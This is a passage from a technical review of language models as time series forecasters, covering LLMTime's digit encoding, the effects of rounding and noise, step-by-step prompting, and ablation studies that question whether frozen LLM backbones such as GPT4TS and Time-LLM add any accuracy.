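The LLM continues the string one token at a time, sampling each token from the probabilities it predicts. LLMTime repeats this about 20 times. The median of the samples at each time step is the point forecast, and their spread gives the quantiles. Each continuation is a complete path, so the set also shows how demand in one hour is related to demand in another.

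LLMTime can also turn the token probabilities into a density, which allows scoring by log loss. Suppose the LLM gives the digit 5 a probability of 0.2, then 0 a probability of 0.25, then a comma a probability of 0.8. The number written as 5 0 has a probability of 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.04. It covers rescaled values from 0.50 to 0.51, or demand from 24.00 to 24.08 gigawatts. Spreading 0.04 evenly over 0.08 gigawatts gives a density of 0.5 per gigawatt. In general, with $n$ decimals in base $B$ and a probability $p_k$ for the interval that contains $z$,

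$$\log p(z) = \log p_k + n \log B + \log\left|\frac{dx}{dz}\right|$$

where the last term undoes the rescaling. In the example it is $\log(1/8)$, and 0.04 × 100 / 8 is again 0.5.

Gruver and colleagues used these likelihoods to choose the scaling and the number of decimals for GPT-3 on the Darts series. They held out the last part of the history and kept the settings under which the LLM assigned it the highest probability. Their forecasts were "zero-shot" in that they did not train the weights, but they did tune these settings to each series.

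They also trained a small network from scratch on digit strings, with only 200 samples from each of several distributions. It fitted skewed, two-peaked and heavy-tailed shapes as well as or better than standard density estimators. Splitting numbers into digits therefore does not in itself prevent a model from learning a distribution.

### The results of 2023

Gruver and colleagues tested the models on eight single series from Darts, such as monthly airline passengers and milk production, and on 19 datasets from the Monash archive. They also used five datasets from the Informer benchmark, including electricity, traffic and weather, each with many parallel series. They ran both GPT-3 and the largest LLaMA-2 model on Darts and Monash, but only LLaMA-2 on the Informer data because GPT-3 was too expensive.

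LLMTime came first or second on average absolute error in each collection. On Darts it also had the best overall likelihood and CRPS, ahead of ARIMA (a classical statistical model) and several neural networks trained on the series. On Informer it was best on some datasets and worst on others. To save money, Gruver and colleagues scored only the last 96 or 192 steps of each Informer series, so the Informer averages depend on a single stretch of time.

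Because the benchmarks are public, GPT-3 might have seen them during training. The LLMTime paper therefore also tested it on three series recorded after its training data ended in September 2021: Istanbul traffic, a Taiwanese share price and Turkish electricity. GPT-3 matched or beat the other methods on the last 30 values of each. Memorisation alone is therefore unlikely to explain its performance, but three short windows cannot show how much leakage contributed to the benchmark scores.

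Among models without chat training, those that scored higher on a broad exam of academic knowledge also forecast better. GPT-4 did not fit this pattern, and its CRPS on Darts was clearly higher (worse) than that of the older GPT-3. Several factors may explain this. GPT-4's tokeniser did not allow the one-digit-per-token format. OpenAI did not release its likelihoods, so Gruver and colleagues could not tune its settings and used the same ones for every dataset. OpenAI had also trained it on human ratings of its answers, which is known to make a model's stated probabilities less reliable.

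LLaMA-2 allows a cleaner comparison because each size has a base version and a chat version. The chat versions generally forecast markedly worse, which suggests that chat training is the cause. All these models are long obsolete, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, whose scores appear later in the discussion of GIFT-Eval-CTX.

### What rounding costs

Dai and colleagues call the conversion to text tokens lossy. The part of the loss that comes from rounding is easy to calculate. If a forecaster writes whole numbers from 0 to 999, the rounding error is spread evenly between −½ and ½, and its variance is

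$$\int_{-1/2}^{1/2} e^2\,de = \frac{1}{12} \approx 0.083$$

If a series has unpredictable noise with a standard deviation of 20, even a perfect forecaster has a mean squared error of 400. Rounding raises this to 400.083, an increase of about 0.02%.

More digits reduce rounding error but use more tokens. The last column below shows how much history fits in 2,048 tokens if each value also needs a comma.

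| Digits per value | Step size | Variance from rounding | Increase in squared error | Values in 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 833 | 208% | 1,024 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.3 | 2.1% | 682 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.02% | 512 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.00083 | 0.0002% | 409 |

The loss from rounding to three digits is negligible for a noisy series, and a fourth digit would reduce the history that fits in the context window by a fifth for almost no benefit. Rounding matters more when a series has very little noise, and most in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow. The same formula applies to the value bins of Chronos, a TSFM that also rounds.

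### Order, distance and length

The digit format has a more serious problem than rounding, which is that the similarity of two numbers' digits can be a poor guide to how close their values are. Readings of 399 and 400 are almost equal but have no digit in common, while 400 and 900 are far apart but differ in only one digit. An LLM has learned from text how numbers are ordered, but it has to apply that knowledge at every step, while a model that receives the value itself already has the order in its input.

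Training by next-token prediction does not reward near misses. Suppose the true value is 400 and two forecasters each give it a probability of 0.1, but one puts the rest on 410 and the other puts the rest on 900. Both have a log loss of 2.30, but their CRPS values, which depend on distance from the true value, are 8.1 and 405.

(This is a problem of efficiency more than of principle. Log loss is lowest, on average, for the true distribution, so a model with enough numerical training data would learn to put its probability near 400. It would just need more examples to get there.)

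Digit strings are also long. At three digits and a comma per value, 512 values take 2,048 tokens, while a model that reads patches of 32 values needs only 16. Attention therefore makes about 4.2 million comparisons for the digit string and 256 for the patches. GPT-3 could take in only about 300 observations, and two of the eight Darts series were longer than that. A forecast of 192 values takes 768 tokens, and the LLM conditions each one on all the tokens it has already generated.

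In *Speaking Numbers to LLMs*, Cao, Lei and colleagues (2026) tried to fix how LLMs represent digits. Their method, TempoWave, replaces the LLM's learned vectors for the ten digits with fixed ones. It builds these by placing the digits at evenly spaced points on a line and calculating the heights of wavelets of several shapes and widths at each point. A wavelet is a short wave that dies away on both sides. Cao and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight LLM, with the usual next-token loss.

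They describe these vectors as capturing both local fluctuations and global structure, but the vectors cannot capture these features of the series, because each one depends on a single digit and on nothing before or after it. A digit also has the same vector in the hundreds place as in the units place, so 399 and 400 still differ in all three positions. *Enhancing Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting via Wavelet-Based Tokenization* instead applies wavelets to the series itself.

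TempoWave nevertheless had the best score on seven of ten measures across five datasets that pair a series with text. On Bitcoin prices, its root mean squared error was 0.80, compared with 1.71 for the same LLM using FoNE, which builds number vectors from sines and cosines. The main comparison does not include Qwen fine-tuned in the same way with its ordinary digit vectors, so it is unclear how much of TempoWave's success comes from the wavelets and how much from fine-tuning.

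The experiments that removed context are more informative. The full prompt includes dates, weather and similar facts, plus Catch22, a set of 22 summary statistics such as autocorrelation. On Paris traffic, removing the dates and other facts raised the error only from 0.171 to 0.180, but removing the statistics raised it to 0.265. If Cao and colleagues computed the statistics from the input history, the digits already contained that information and the fine-tuned LLM failed to extract it.

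### Small noise

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters*, repeated the LLMTime comparison with stronger opponents. The most striking were two linear models that learned only from the input the LLM received. For the transformer data, that meant 384 time steps of seven parallel series. Park and colleagues cut them into 1,351 overlapping windows and trained the model to predict the second half of each window from the first. These are the mean absolute errors for the next 192 steps:

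| Forecaster | Electricity transformer | Exchange rates | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, LLMTime prompt | 0.232 | 0.360 | 0.188 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 0.282 | 0.365 | 0.195 |
| ARIMA | 0.340 | 0.346 | 0.310 |
| DLinear-S (linear) | 0.204 | 0.230 | 0.164 |
| RLinear-S (linear) | 0.182 | 0.257 | 0.139 |

The linear models were more accurate than the LLMs on all three, and they took less time even with training included. They had an advantage because they learned from all the parallel series together, while the LLM forecast each one alone. The linear models were also more accurate when Park and colleagues scored the main series of each dataset over the whole test period. On the transformer data, RLinear-S had an error of 0.139, compared with 0.339 for GPT-4o.

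Park and colleagues attribute poor forecasts to noise. GPT-4 almost perfectly continued series computed from formulas, but its error rose sharply when they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to values between 0 and 1. In a prompt with three decimals, that is one unit in the last digit. Although such noise barely affects the values, it changes the written number about 63% of the time and leaves five consecutive numbers unchanged less than 1% of the time, so the text loses its regularity.

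They also added noise to eight real series from the LLMTime tests. On the original data, GPT-4 had an error of 0.696, slightly better than the linear models' 0.707 and 0.718. With Gaussian noise, GPT-4's error rose by 5%, LLaMA-3 70B's by 27% and LLaMA-3 8B's by 43%, while LLaMA-2 7B's did not rise. The linear models' errors changed by less than 0.2%. Sensitivity to noise is therefore common among these LLMs but varies widely, and model size does not explain the variation. Smoothing the input before forecasting helped in some cases and hurt in others.

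The suggested cause is that tokens magnify small numerical differences. This explanation fits the results, but Park and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish the mechanism.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection*. They found that adding noise to the series before writing it out as digits improved forecasts. They made several copies of the history with different random noise, had the LLM forecast from each, and took the median of the forecasts. Noise of 0.5% to 2% of the series' standard deviation worked best.

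The disagreement has more to do with the kind of series the noise is added to. A series generated by a formula is regular down to the last digit, and noise destroys that regularity. In most real series the last digits are already close to random, so noise removes less regularity. The size of the noise does not explain the disagreement, because the noise that disrupted GPT-4's forecasts was even smaller than Yin and colleagues recommend. A sine wave between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.35, and the noise was about 0.3% of that.

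Averaging over many copies also matters. Suppose the unpredictable future contributes 9 to the variance of a forecast's error, and the LLM's reactions to meaningless last digits contribute another 4. A single prompt then has a mean squared error of 13. Averaging over ten copies with independent reactions reduces the second part to 0.4 and the total to 9.4. This helps only because the LLM reacts to digits it should ignore, which is the weakness Park and colleagues found. They gave the LLM only one noisy version of each series, so they could not average out its reactions.

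This explanation would need a further test. LLMTime already takes a median over several continuations of one prompt, so a fair test would compare 20 continuations of one noisy copy with one continuation of each of 20 noisy copies.

The gains that Yin and colleagues report also come partly from selection. For each benchmark dataset, they give the best result over the noise levels they tried, such as a fall in error from 0.330 to 0.181 for Istanbul traffic. A real forecaster would have to choose the noise level beforehand. Selection doesn't fully explain the gains in their most complete comparison, which tested nine LLMs at five noise levels on one transformer dataset, because 42 of the 45 combinations beat LLMTime. But the right level is hard to guess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error fell by 63% at one level and rose by 4% at another.

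The improvement was 7% to 17% on artificial series, which no LLM could have memorised, and 15% on hourly Dow Jones values from mid-2025. Yin and colleagues report gains on more real series from outside the LLMs' training data in the version published in 2026.

Yin and colleagues also try to prove that noise reduces error, but their proof does not show it. Their inequality concerns the average signed error (forecast minus target). Lowering that average helps if the forecasts were too high and hurts if they were too low.

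### Forecasting step by step

LLMTime has the LLM output its forecast immediately. Writing out the reasoning first helps LLMs with many mathematical problems, but in the table above, GPT-4o did slightly worse on all three datasets when it first analyzed the trend and seasonality.

Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *TFRBench*, made the same comparison with newer LLMs on ten datasets. For Google's Gemini-3-Pro the effect depended on the data:

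| Dataset | MASE, direct | MASE, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1.037 | 0.834 |
| Car parts sales | 0.821 | 0.672 |
| Amazon share price | 0.715 | 1.114 |

Solar output and parts sales have patterns that an analysis can pick out, but daily share prices have very few. Ahamed and colleagues found that, for share prices, the LLM made up a story about where the price was heading and then forecast accordingly, which they call narrative bias. Step-by-step analysis made forecasts from the smaller open-weight model Gemma-3-27B much worse on both datasets they tried, raising its MASE on solar power from 3.6 to 6.2.

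The models may have reasoned even in the direct setting, because Ahamed and colleagues left the reasoning models on their default settings, and such models may work through a problem internally before answering. The comparison therefore tests the effect of adding a written analysis to any internal reasoning. Even with a written analysis, Gemini-3-Pro did not reach the 0.732 that TimesFM-2.5, a numerical TSFM, scored on solar power.

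TFRBench's main result is a larger gain, with the share of successful forecasts rising from 40.2% to 56.6% when the prompt included the benchmark's own written analyses. But the process that produced those analyses used information from the forecast period. An LLM agent looked up events from that period, other agents wrote several candidate analyses, and the system kept the one whose forecast scored best, using the true outcome as part of the score. If the best one still failed, the agents received feedback and tried again, up to three times. A forecaster cannot select analyses this way because the outcome has not happened yet.

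Ahamed and colleagues argue that the feedback corrects real errors, because success on solar power rose from 39.1% with one round to 70.4% with three and 88.0% with six. Repeated guessing would also raise the success rate with each added round. If each round independently had a 39.1% chance of success and the system kept any success, the rate would be $1 - 0.609^3 \approx 77\%$ after three rounds and 95% after six.

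Ahamed and colleagues count a model as beating the seasonal naive forecast if its MASE is below 1. This criterion is also flawed, because the model in the electricity example beat that forecast with a MASE of 1.5.

In a smaller experiment on contextual knowledge, Ahamed and colleagues gave the LLMs the true future events for 100 cases, and the average MASE only fell from 1.78 to 1.76. Either the events had little effect on these series or the LLMs could not turn them into numerical forecasts. The benchmark does not distinguish between these explanations, which would require tasks where the text is known to affect the series.

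### What prompting leaves unused

An LLM might also represent a series well internally but fail to express this in words or digits. Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, tested this on six datasets, including muscle signals and recordings of human movement. The task was to assign each recording to a class, not to forecast. They wrote the values in LLMTime's digit format and added a chart of the same data.

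The researchers first asked three LLMs (versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen that accept images) to pick the class. Then they ignored the answers and took the vector that each layer had computed for the last token of the prompt. They used these vectors to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that can only weight and add a vector's components. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

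| | Prompting | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.150 | 0.611 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.649 |
| Qwen | 0.242 | 0.672 |
| Network with random weights | – | 0.583 |

Schumacher and colleagues conclude that the LLMs hold much more information about the series than their answers show. Prompting did do worse than the probe, and even worse than choosing classes at random, which scored 0.296. But the comparison was uneven, because the probe learned from labelled examples while the LLM had to name the class without seeing any.

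In the last row of the table, a probe on an untrained network with random weights scored 0.583. On the muscle signals it scored 0.933, while Llama scored 0.175 with prompting and 1.00 with a probe. Most of the improvement over prompting therefore comes from training a classifier on almost any rich transformation of the input. Pretraining on language added between 0.03 and 0.09. With digits alone and no chart, the random network scored 0.572, compared with 0.547 for Llama, 0.579 for Mistral and 0.633 for Qwen, the only model that was clearly better.

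Specialised time series encoders did better than the pretrained layers, averaging 0.76 to 0.79. The results do support one modest point in favour of LLMs: a bad answer to a prompt does not prove that the model lacks the information internally. Using the LLM as a backbone is one way to try to extract that information. Testing whether the pretrained layers then contribute anything requires the same control, replacing them with random or much simpler layers.

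## Language models as frozen backbones: the ablation dispute

An LLM used as a backbone receives the series as vectors rather than digits, which avoids the rounding and irregular digit patterns that affect LLMTime. Dai and colleagues also object that a model trained on text has contextual but not generative knowledge, and this objection still applies. Researchers have tested it with ablations, removing or replacing the LLM to see whether the forecasts get worse.

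### From demand readings to vectors

Suppose the grid operator has two weeks of hourly demand, or 336 values, and wants to forecast the next 168. A typical backbone forecaster subtracts the mean of the 336 values and divides by their standard deviation. It then cuts the result into 14 patches of 24 hours. A trained linear layer, the encoder, converts each patch into a vector of the same length as the LLM's word vectors. That length is 768 for the smallest GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that most of these studies use. The LLM's layers process the 14 vectors as if they were 14 words. A trained output layer then computes all 168 forecasts at once from the resulting 14 × 768 = 10,752 numbers. Finally, the forecaster undoes the normalisation.

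The trained parts are small compared with the LLM but large compared with a simple forecaster. The output layer in this example has 10,752 × 168 = 1,806,336 weights. A linear forecast, which computes each future value as a weighted sum of the 336 past ones, needs only 56,448. If the operator deleted the LLM and connected the encoder directly to the output layer, the remaining system could still produce any linear forecast. Linear models were more accurate than GPT-4o in Park and colleagues' tests, so the trained parts may be good forecasters without the LLM.

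The number of trainable parameters varies greatly between systems. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) describes a frozen GPT-2 whose output layer uses only the last patch's vector, so training changes about 197,000 of 124 million parameters. *PowerPM* (2024), a paper on a model for power systems, reports 24 million trainable parameters for GPT4TS and 59 million for Time-LLM, two backbone methods it uses as baselines.

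### GPT4TS and Time-LLM

In *One Fits All*, Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2023) introduced GPT4TS, also called OneFitsAll in other papers. It freezes GPT-2's attention and feed-forward layers, which hold most of what the model learned from text. Training adjusts the encoder, the output layer, the vectors that mark each patch's position, and the normalisation steps between layers. They say they used a model trained on other data because time series data are scarce. They attribute its success to attention behaving much like principal component analysis (a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most), an explanation that does not involve the meaning of words.

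*Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) had already shown that a GPT-2 with frozen attention layers could learn to compare two strings of bits. A network with attention layers frozen at random values also solved the task.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Time-LLM*, tried to make more use of language. (Jin also led the 2024 position paper that proposed LLMs as the hub of time series analysis.) Their method leaves every weight of the LLM unchanged, and the default LLM is Llama-7B. After encoding the patches, it rewrites each one in terms of the LLM's vocabulary. It first forms a small set of "text prototypes", each a learned combination of word vectors, and then applies cross-attention:

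$$Z = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the patches, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prototypes. The softmax turns a patch's match scores with the prototypes into weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three prototypes give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the patch becomes a mixture of the three prototypes' values in those proportions. Jin and colleagues imagine prototypes that correspond to phrases such as "short up" and "steady down".

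They say that this represents patches without leaving the space the LLM learned from text. The method does not guarantee this, because trained matrices transform the prototypes before and after the mixing, and the result can be far from any word vector. Even a plain weighted sum of word vectors need not resemble a word. An LLM has tens of thousands of word vectors, each with far fewer components, so weighted sums of them can generally produce any vector.

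Time-LLM also puts a text prompt before the patches. The prompt contains a description of the dataset, the task and statistics of the input, including its minimum, maximum, median, trend direction and five strongest lags. All of this is either the same for every forecast or calculated from the history. These experiments did not include prompts with news of upcoming events, such as a heatwave announcement.

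Time-LLM's mean squared error on eight standard datasets was 12% lower on average than that of GPT4TS, but only 1.4% lower than that of PatchTST, a patch-based network trained from scratch. With just the first 5% of the training data, Time-LLM's error was more than 20% lower than PatchTST's.

Jin and colleagues attributed this to the LLM's ability to transfer knowledge. Removing the cross-attention raised the error by 9.2%, and removing the prompt raised it by more than 8%. They also built a version without the LLM but reported only its size, memory use and speed, not its accuracy, which would have been the most informative result in the paper.

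### Removing the language model

Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) made the missing comparison in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* They tested Time-LLM, GPT4TS and CALF, a third method built on GPT-2. CALF uses two copies of the LLM. One is frozen and receives inputs matched to word vectors, as in Time-LLM. The other receives the series and is fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to its layers. Training encourages the two copies to produce similar representations, and the second copy makes the forecast.

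Tan and colleagues built three altered versions of each method. The first removed the LLM and passed the encoded series straight to the output layer. The second replaced the LLM with a single attention layer, and the third replaced it with a single transformer block, the unit of attention and feed-forward layers that an LLM repeats many times. They trained the new layers from random weights, along with the rest of the system. They used the eight datasets from the original papers and five others, including taxi rides, cash withdrawals and Covid deaths. With two error measures per dataset, this gave 26 comparisons per method.

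The second column below shows how often at least one replacement had a lower error than the original. The last column compares the original only with the version without an LLM, using the averages that Tan and colleagues report.

| Method | At least one replacement better | No LLM better / LLM better / tied |
|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 26 of 26 | 16 / 9 / 1 |
| CALF | 22 of 26 | 18 / 7 / 1 |
| GPT4TS | 19 of 26 | 13 / 11 / 2 |

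The second column makes the LLMs look worse than they are, because it compares each one with the best of three replacements. If all four versions were equally good and differed only by chance, at least one replacement would do better than the LLM in three cases out of four, or 19.5 of 26. The result for GPT4TS is what chance alone would produce. The direct comparison is fairer. The version with no LLM did better in 47 of its 78 cases and worse in 27.

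Many of the differences in error are tiny. On one of the hourly electricity-transformer datasets, GPT4TS had a mean absolute error of 0.420 with the LLM and 0.422 without it. But the LLM is a bad choice even when accuracy is equal, because it takes so much more computing time. Training Time-LLM on the weather data took 3,003 minutes, or about 50 hours, while the replacements took about two minutes. Time-LLM also took 28 times as long as its replacements to produce a forecast, on average, while GPT4TS took 2.3 times as long and CALF 1.2 times.

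The result for Time-LLM depends partly on how well Tan and colleagues reproduced it. They describe the reproduction as successful, but its mean squared error on the influenza data was 2.017, compared with 1.435 in the original paper. With the original paper's figures, Time-LLM would have a lower squared error than all three replacements on six of the eight standard datasets. This doesn't show that Time-LLM is better, because whatever raised its error in the reproduction might also have raised the replacements' errors, but it does make the result of 26 out of 26 weaker evidence against Time-LLM.

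### Few examples and shuffled inputs

Tan and colleagues also repeated the test with 10% of the training data, where Jin and colleagues had reported larger gains. CALF did worse than its replacements in 12 of 14 cases. Time-LLM did better, beating the version with no LLM in seven cases, losing in six and tying in one. On one of the hourly transformer datasets, its squared error was 11% lower. These Time-LLM scores came from the original paper rather than a new run, which may have helped it.

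Tan and colleagues also shuffled the order of the input values. They reasoned that if the LLM made a forecaster especially good at representing order, shuffling should increase the error more in the version with the LLM. On the hourly transformer data, complete shuffling raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and the errors of the versions without the LLM by 50% to 56%. They concluded that the LLMs have no unique ability to represent sequence.

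The influenza results fit this less neatly. Shuffling raised Time-LLM's error by 99% and its replacements' errors by 73% to 77%. For the other two methods, error rose more for some replacements than for the LLM version and less for others. The test is also indirect, because a rise in error shows that the system uses order but not which component does. Even a linear forecast depends on order, since it gives each past hour its own weight.

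They also replaced the weights of CALF's LLM with random ones, which removed anything it had learned from text. When both LLMs were trainable, the random one had the lower error in 9 of 16 cases, but all of its weights were trained, while the pretrained LLM trained only its LoRA matrices. When both were frozen, the pretrained LLM was better in 14 of 16 cases, though by about 3% at most. Pretraining on text therefore helps somewhat, but the advantage disappears once the random weights can be trained on the series. The same pattern appears in a much larger experiment described below.

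### What a small dataset can hide

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability*, accept these results but argue that the test could not have detected a useful backbone. On a small dataset, the encoder and output layer can learn to forecast by themselves, so the backbone between them makes little difference.

Zhang and colleagues compared three frozen backbones of identical architecture: GPT-2 with its text-trained weights, a model with diagonal weight matrices that mostly passed its input through, and a model pretrained on a large collection of time series. They trained a new encoder and output layer for each on small public datasets and found no significant difference between the three. Since this test showed no benefit even from pretraining on time series, it could not be expected to show one from pretraining on text.

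(For someone who has one small dataset and wants to forecast it, the conclusion of Tan and colleagues still holds. An LLM that makes no detectable difference is not worth 50 hours of training.)

Training the encoder on one small dataset and testing it on another does not solve the problem. With a frozen backbone, the squared error on hourly data from electrical transformers was 0.368 when the encoder and output layer were trained on electricity consumption, but 1.079 when they were trained on exchange rates. This nearly threefold difference from the choice of training data would hide most effects of the LLM.

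Zhang and colleagues therefore trained on about 100 million samples from many domains and then forecast seven other datasets zero-shot. Each model received 672 past values in seven patches and predicted the next 96. The table gives the mean squared error for five of the datasets, on normalised data:

| | Transformer (hourly) | Transformer (15 min) | Traffic | Electricity | Exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
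| Frozen diagonal backbone | 0.381 | 0.323 | 1.508 | 0.921 | 0.553 |
| Linear model | 0.271 | 0.195 | 0.708 | 0.253 | 0.205 |
| Frozen GPT-2 | 0.273 | 0.209 | 0.639 | 0.263 | 0.131 |
| GPT-2 architecture, backbone trained on series | 0.291 | 0.220 | 0.577 | 0.232 | 0.128 |
| GPT-2 architecture, everything trained on series | 0.269 | 0.199 | 0.508 | 0.198 | 0.119 |

The model in the last row outperformed the frozen GPT-2 on all seven datasets. It has the same architecture and was trained on the same series, so text-trained weights are a poor substitute for weights trained on time series.

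It is harder to say whether the text-trained weights are better than nothing. Zhang and colleagues credit GPT-2 with some forecasting ability because it did far better than the diagonal backbone. But the diagonal backbone also did far worse than a small linear model, so it damaged the forecast. The frozen GPT-2 did worse than the linear model on three of these five datasets and better on traffic and exchange rates. Its error on exchange rates was about a third lower.

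They also estimated how much time series data GPT-2's text training is worth. A randomly initialised backbone needed 15 to 50 million samples to match the frozen GPT-2. This probably overstates GPT-2's value, because the new backbone had to use the encoder and output layer fitted to GPT-2. The result also doesn't show that using GPT-2 reduces the data needed by 15 million samples, since its encoder and output layer were trained on all 100 million samples.

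When Zhang and colleagues let GPT-2's pretrained weights change during training on the series, the model performed within about 3% of one that started from random weights, and slightly worse on most datasets. The developers of Chronos also compared pretrained and random starting weights, and the discussion of numerical foundation models covers their comparison.

### Patches that look like words

Zhang and colleagues used the same set-up to test Time-LLM's alignment. Without it, the encoder placed the patches well away from GPT-2's word vectors. Adding Time-LLM's cross-attention, with 1,000 vocabulary items, moved the patches in among the word vectors, but the forecasts became much worse on all seven datasets. The squared error on electricity rose from 0.263 to 0.896.

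Replacing each patch with the single most similar vocabulary item was slightly worse still. It turned series into strings such as "le le st t le le ill", which mean nothing in English.

The errors with cross-attention were within about 3% of the diagonal backbone's on every dataset. Two such different systems would be unlikely to agree that closely if both were using the details of the history. More likely, both were making a crude forecast, such as a typical level. If so, the experiment shows that this version of alignment failed to train properly, and it is weaker evidence about alignment in general.

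### The case for the language model

In *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies were too small to show what an LLM can do, and often used only its first few layers. They assembled 62 datasets with more than 8 billion observations, trained on 55 of them together, and held out seven for zero-shot tests. They used all 12 layers of GPT-2. Each input consisted of 512 past values, split into patches of 32, and a prompt that described the dataset and gave the minimum, maximum and median of those values.

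Qiu and colleagues compared two kinds of alignment. In pre-alignment, cross-attention maps the patches onto the principal components of the word vectors, and the LLM stays frozen. In post-alignment, the patches enter the LLM directly, and training changes the LLM. They cite earlier critics who suspect that such methods achieve only pseudo-alignment, in which the patches are placed among the words or processed alongside them without acquiring anything like a word's meaning.

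Pre-alignment was usually better in their tests, but Zhang and colleagues found the opposite when they added cross-attention. The two versions differ in patch length, prompts and the set of word vectors, and neither study shows which difference matters.

Qiu and colleagues then compared the full system with one whose LLM had random weights and one with no LLM. They tested on 17 datasets, ten of them held-out portions of training datasets and the other seven new. With pre-alignment, the pretrained LLM had a lower squared error than the random one on all 17 and a higher absolute error on only one, a dataset of sap flow in plants. This looks like strong evidence that pretraining on text helps.

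A frozen random LLM is a weak control, however. Its layers scramble the patches, and because those layers cannot change, the encoder and output layer have to compensate. In these tests, the version with a frozen random LLM had a higher absolute error than the version with no LLM on all 17 datasets. On the electricity data, the pretrained LLM beat the random one, with a squared error of 0.168 against 0.184, but still made the forecast worse than using no LLM, which gave an error of 0.158.

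The frozen pretrained LLM had a lower squared error than both alternatives on six of the ten familiar datasets and six of the seven new ones. That falls short of all 17 but is still a real advantage, especially on new data.

Post-alignment provides a better control because the random LLM can learn from the 55 datasets. The pretrained LLM had a lower squared error than the random one on seven of the ten familiar datasets and five of the seven new ones. Its error was about 7% lower on the familiar datasets and 6% lower on the new ones, using the geometric mean of the error ratios. Adding the random LLM to a system without an LLM reduced the error on the new datasets by about 10%, so more of the improvement on new data came from having a large trainable network than from pretraining it on text.

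Qiu and colleagues used one random seed for each model, so it is unclear how much the 6% and 7% would vary between runs. A network with random weights may also need different training settings from a pretrained one, but they appear to have used the same settings for both.

### How much the prompt contributes

The prompts explain more of the improvement than the main comparison suggests. These are the average squared errors on the seven new datasets:

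| | Frozen LLM (pre-alignment) | Trainable LLM (post-alignment) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with prompt | 0.524 | 0.548 |
| Pretrained, without prompt | 0.673 | 0.626 |
| Random weights, with prompt | 0.820 | 0.609 |
| No LLM | 0.761 | 0.694 |

With a frozen LLM, the full system had an error 0.237 lower than the system with no LLM. Removing the prompt raised the error by 0.149, nearly two thirds of that improvement. When the LLM was trainable, a network with random weights and a prompt did slightly better than the pretrained LLM without a prompt. On the ten familiar datasets, the average error was 0.488 for the frozen LLM without a prompt and 0.493 for the system with no LLM, so almost all of the benefit there came from the prompt.

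(This assumes that Qiu and colleagues retrained the models without prompts. If they only deleted the prompts at test time, the models were missing an input they had learned to expect, which would exaggerate the prompts' value.)

The LLM version's advantage may come simply from the minimum, maximum and median in its prompt, rather than from the LLM's understanding of the text. The system normalises each input, which removes its level and scale, and these three values restore some of that information. The version with no LLM had nothing to process the prompt with, so it presumably went without them. A fairer comparison would give it the same values as numerical inputs.

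These averages also depend heavily on two datasets with large errors, wind power and NASDAQ share prices. On NASDAQ, the frozen LLM reduced the error from 1.854 to 0.735, by far the largest improvement in the study. But that dataset has only 1,244 time steps. At the longest horizon, each forecast needs 1,232 of them (512 of history and 720 to predict), so there are only 13 possible starting points, and the forecasts cover almost the same period. Without NASDAQ, the frozen LLM's geometric mean advantage over no LLM on the new datasets falls from 21% to 12%.

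### When the system uses its language model

In a further experiment, Qiu and colleagues added a router that sent each patch either through the LLM or around it. On the new datasets, between 65% and 84% of patches went through the frozen pretrained LLM, but only 14% to 26% went through the frozen random one. They interpret this as evidence that the system uses pretrained knowledge. The result equally supports the view that a frozen random LLM is an obstacle the router learned to avoid. When the random LLM was trainable, 58% to 85% of patches went through it, close to the 69% to 83% for the pretrained one.

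Pretraining helped most on series whose typical values change over time, such as exchange rates. On more regular series, such as traffic and electricity, the encoder and output layer did better without the backbone. Artificial series that varied one property at a time gave similar results. These results suggest when a backbone might help, although the minimum, maximum and median in the prompt should also be most informative for series whose typical values change.

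Qiu and colleagues also report that, with pre-alignment, their system had a lower squared error than Chronos and UniTS on all seven new datasets, and than Moirai on five. These were early TSFMs, from 2024, and the comparison did not include newer ones such as Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. The models were also trained on different data. The trainable LLM that started from random weights beat Chronos on five of the seven datasets. It was trained only on the 55 datasets and their prompts, so it was close to being a TSFM itself. Much of the advantage over Chronos therefore does not require a model pretrained on language.

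### Language, sequences or size

An LLM backbone could improve forecasts because it encodes knowledge about the world, because training on text produces layers that work well on many kinds of sequences, or simply because it adds parameters.

Knowledge about the world is the least likely of these. If it helped, an LLM with more of it should make a better backbone, but the larger studies did not confirm this. Zhang and colleagues tried frozen versions of Qwen-1.8B and LLaMA3-8B, which are far more capable with language than GPT-2, but GPT-2 had the lowest squared error on five of seven datasets. Qiu and colleagues tried two sizes of Qwen-3. Neither improved on GPT-2 when frozen, and both improved on it by 4% or less when trainable. Jin and colleagues found that Llama had a 14.7% lower error than GPT-2, but they compared them on two small datasets.

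Extra parameters clearly help when there is enough data to train them. On single small datasets, Tan and colleagues could replace billions of parameters with a few hundred thousand without losing accuracy. But after training on 55 datasets, a system containing a GPT-2 that started from random weights beat the same system without the GPT-2 on all seven new datasets. This result supports using large numerical models but gives no reason to train them on text first.

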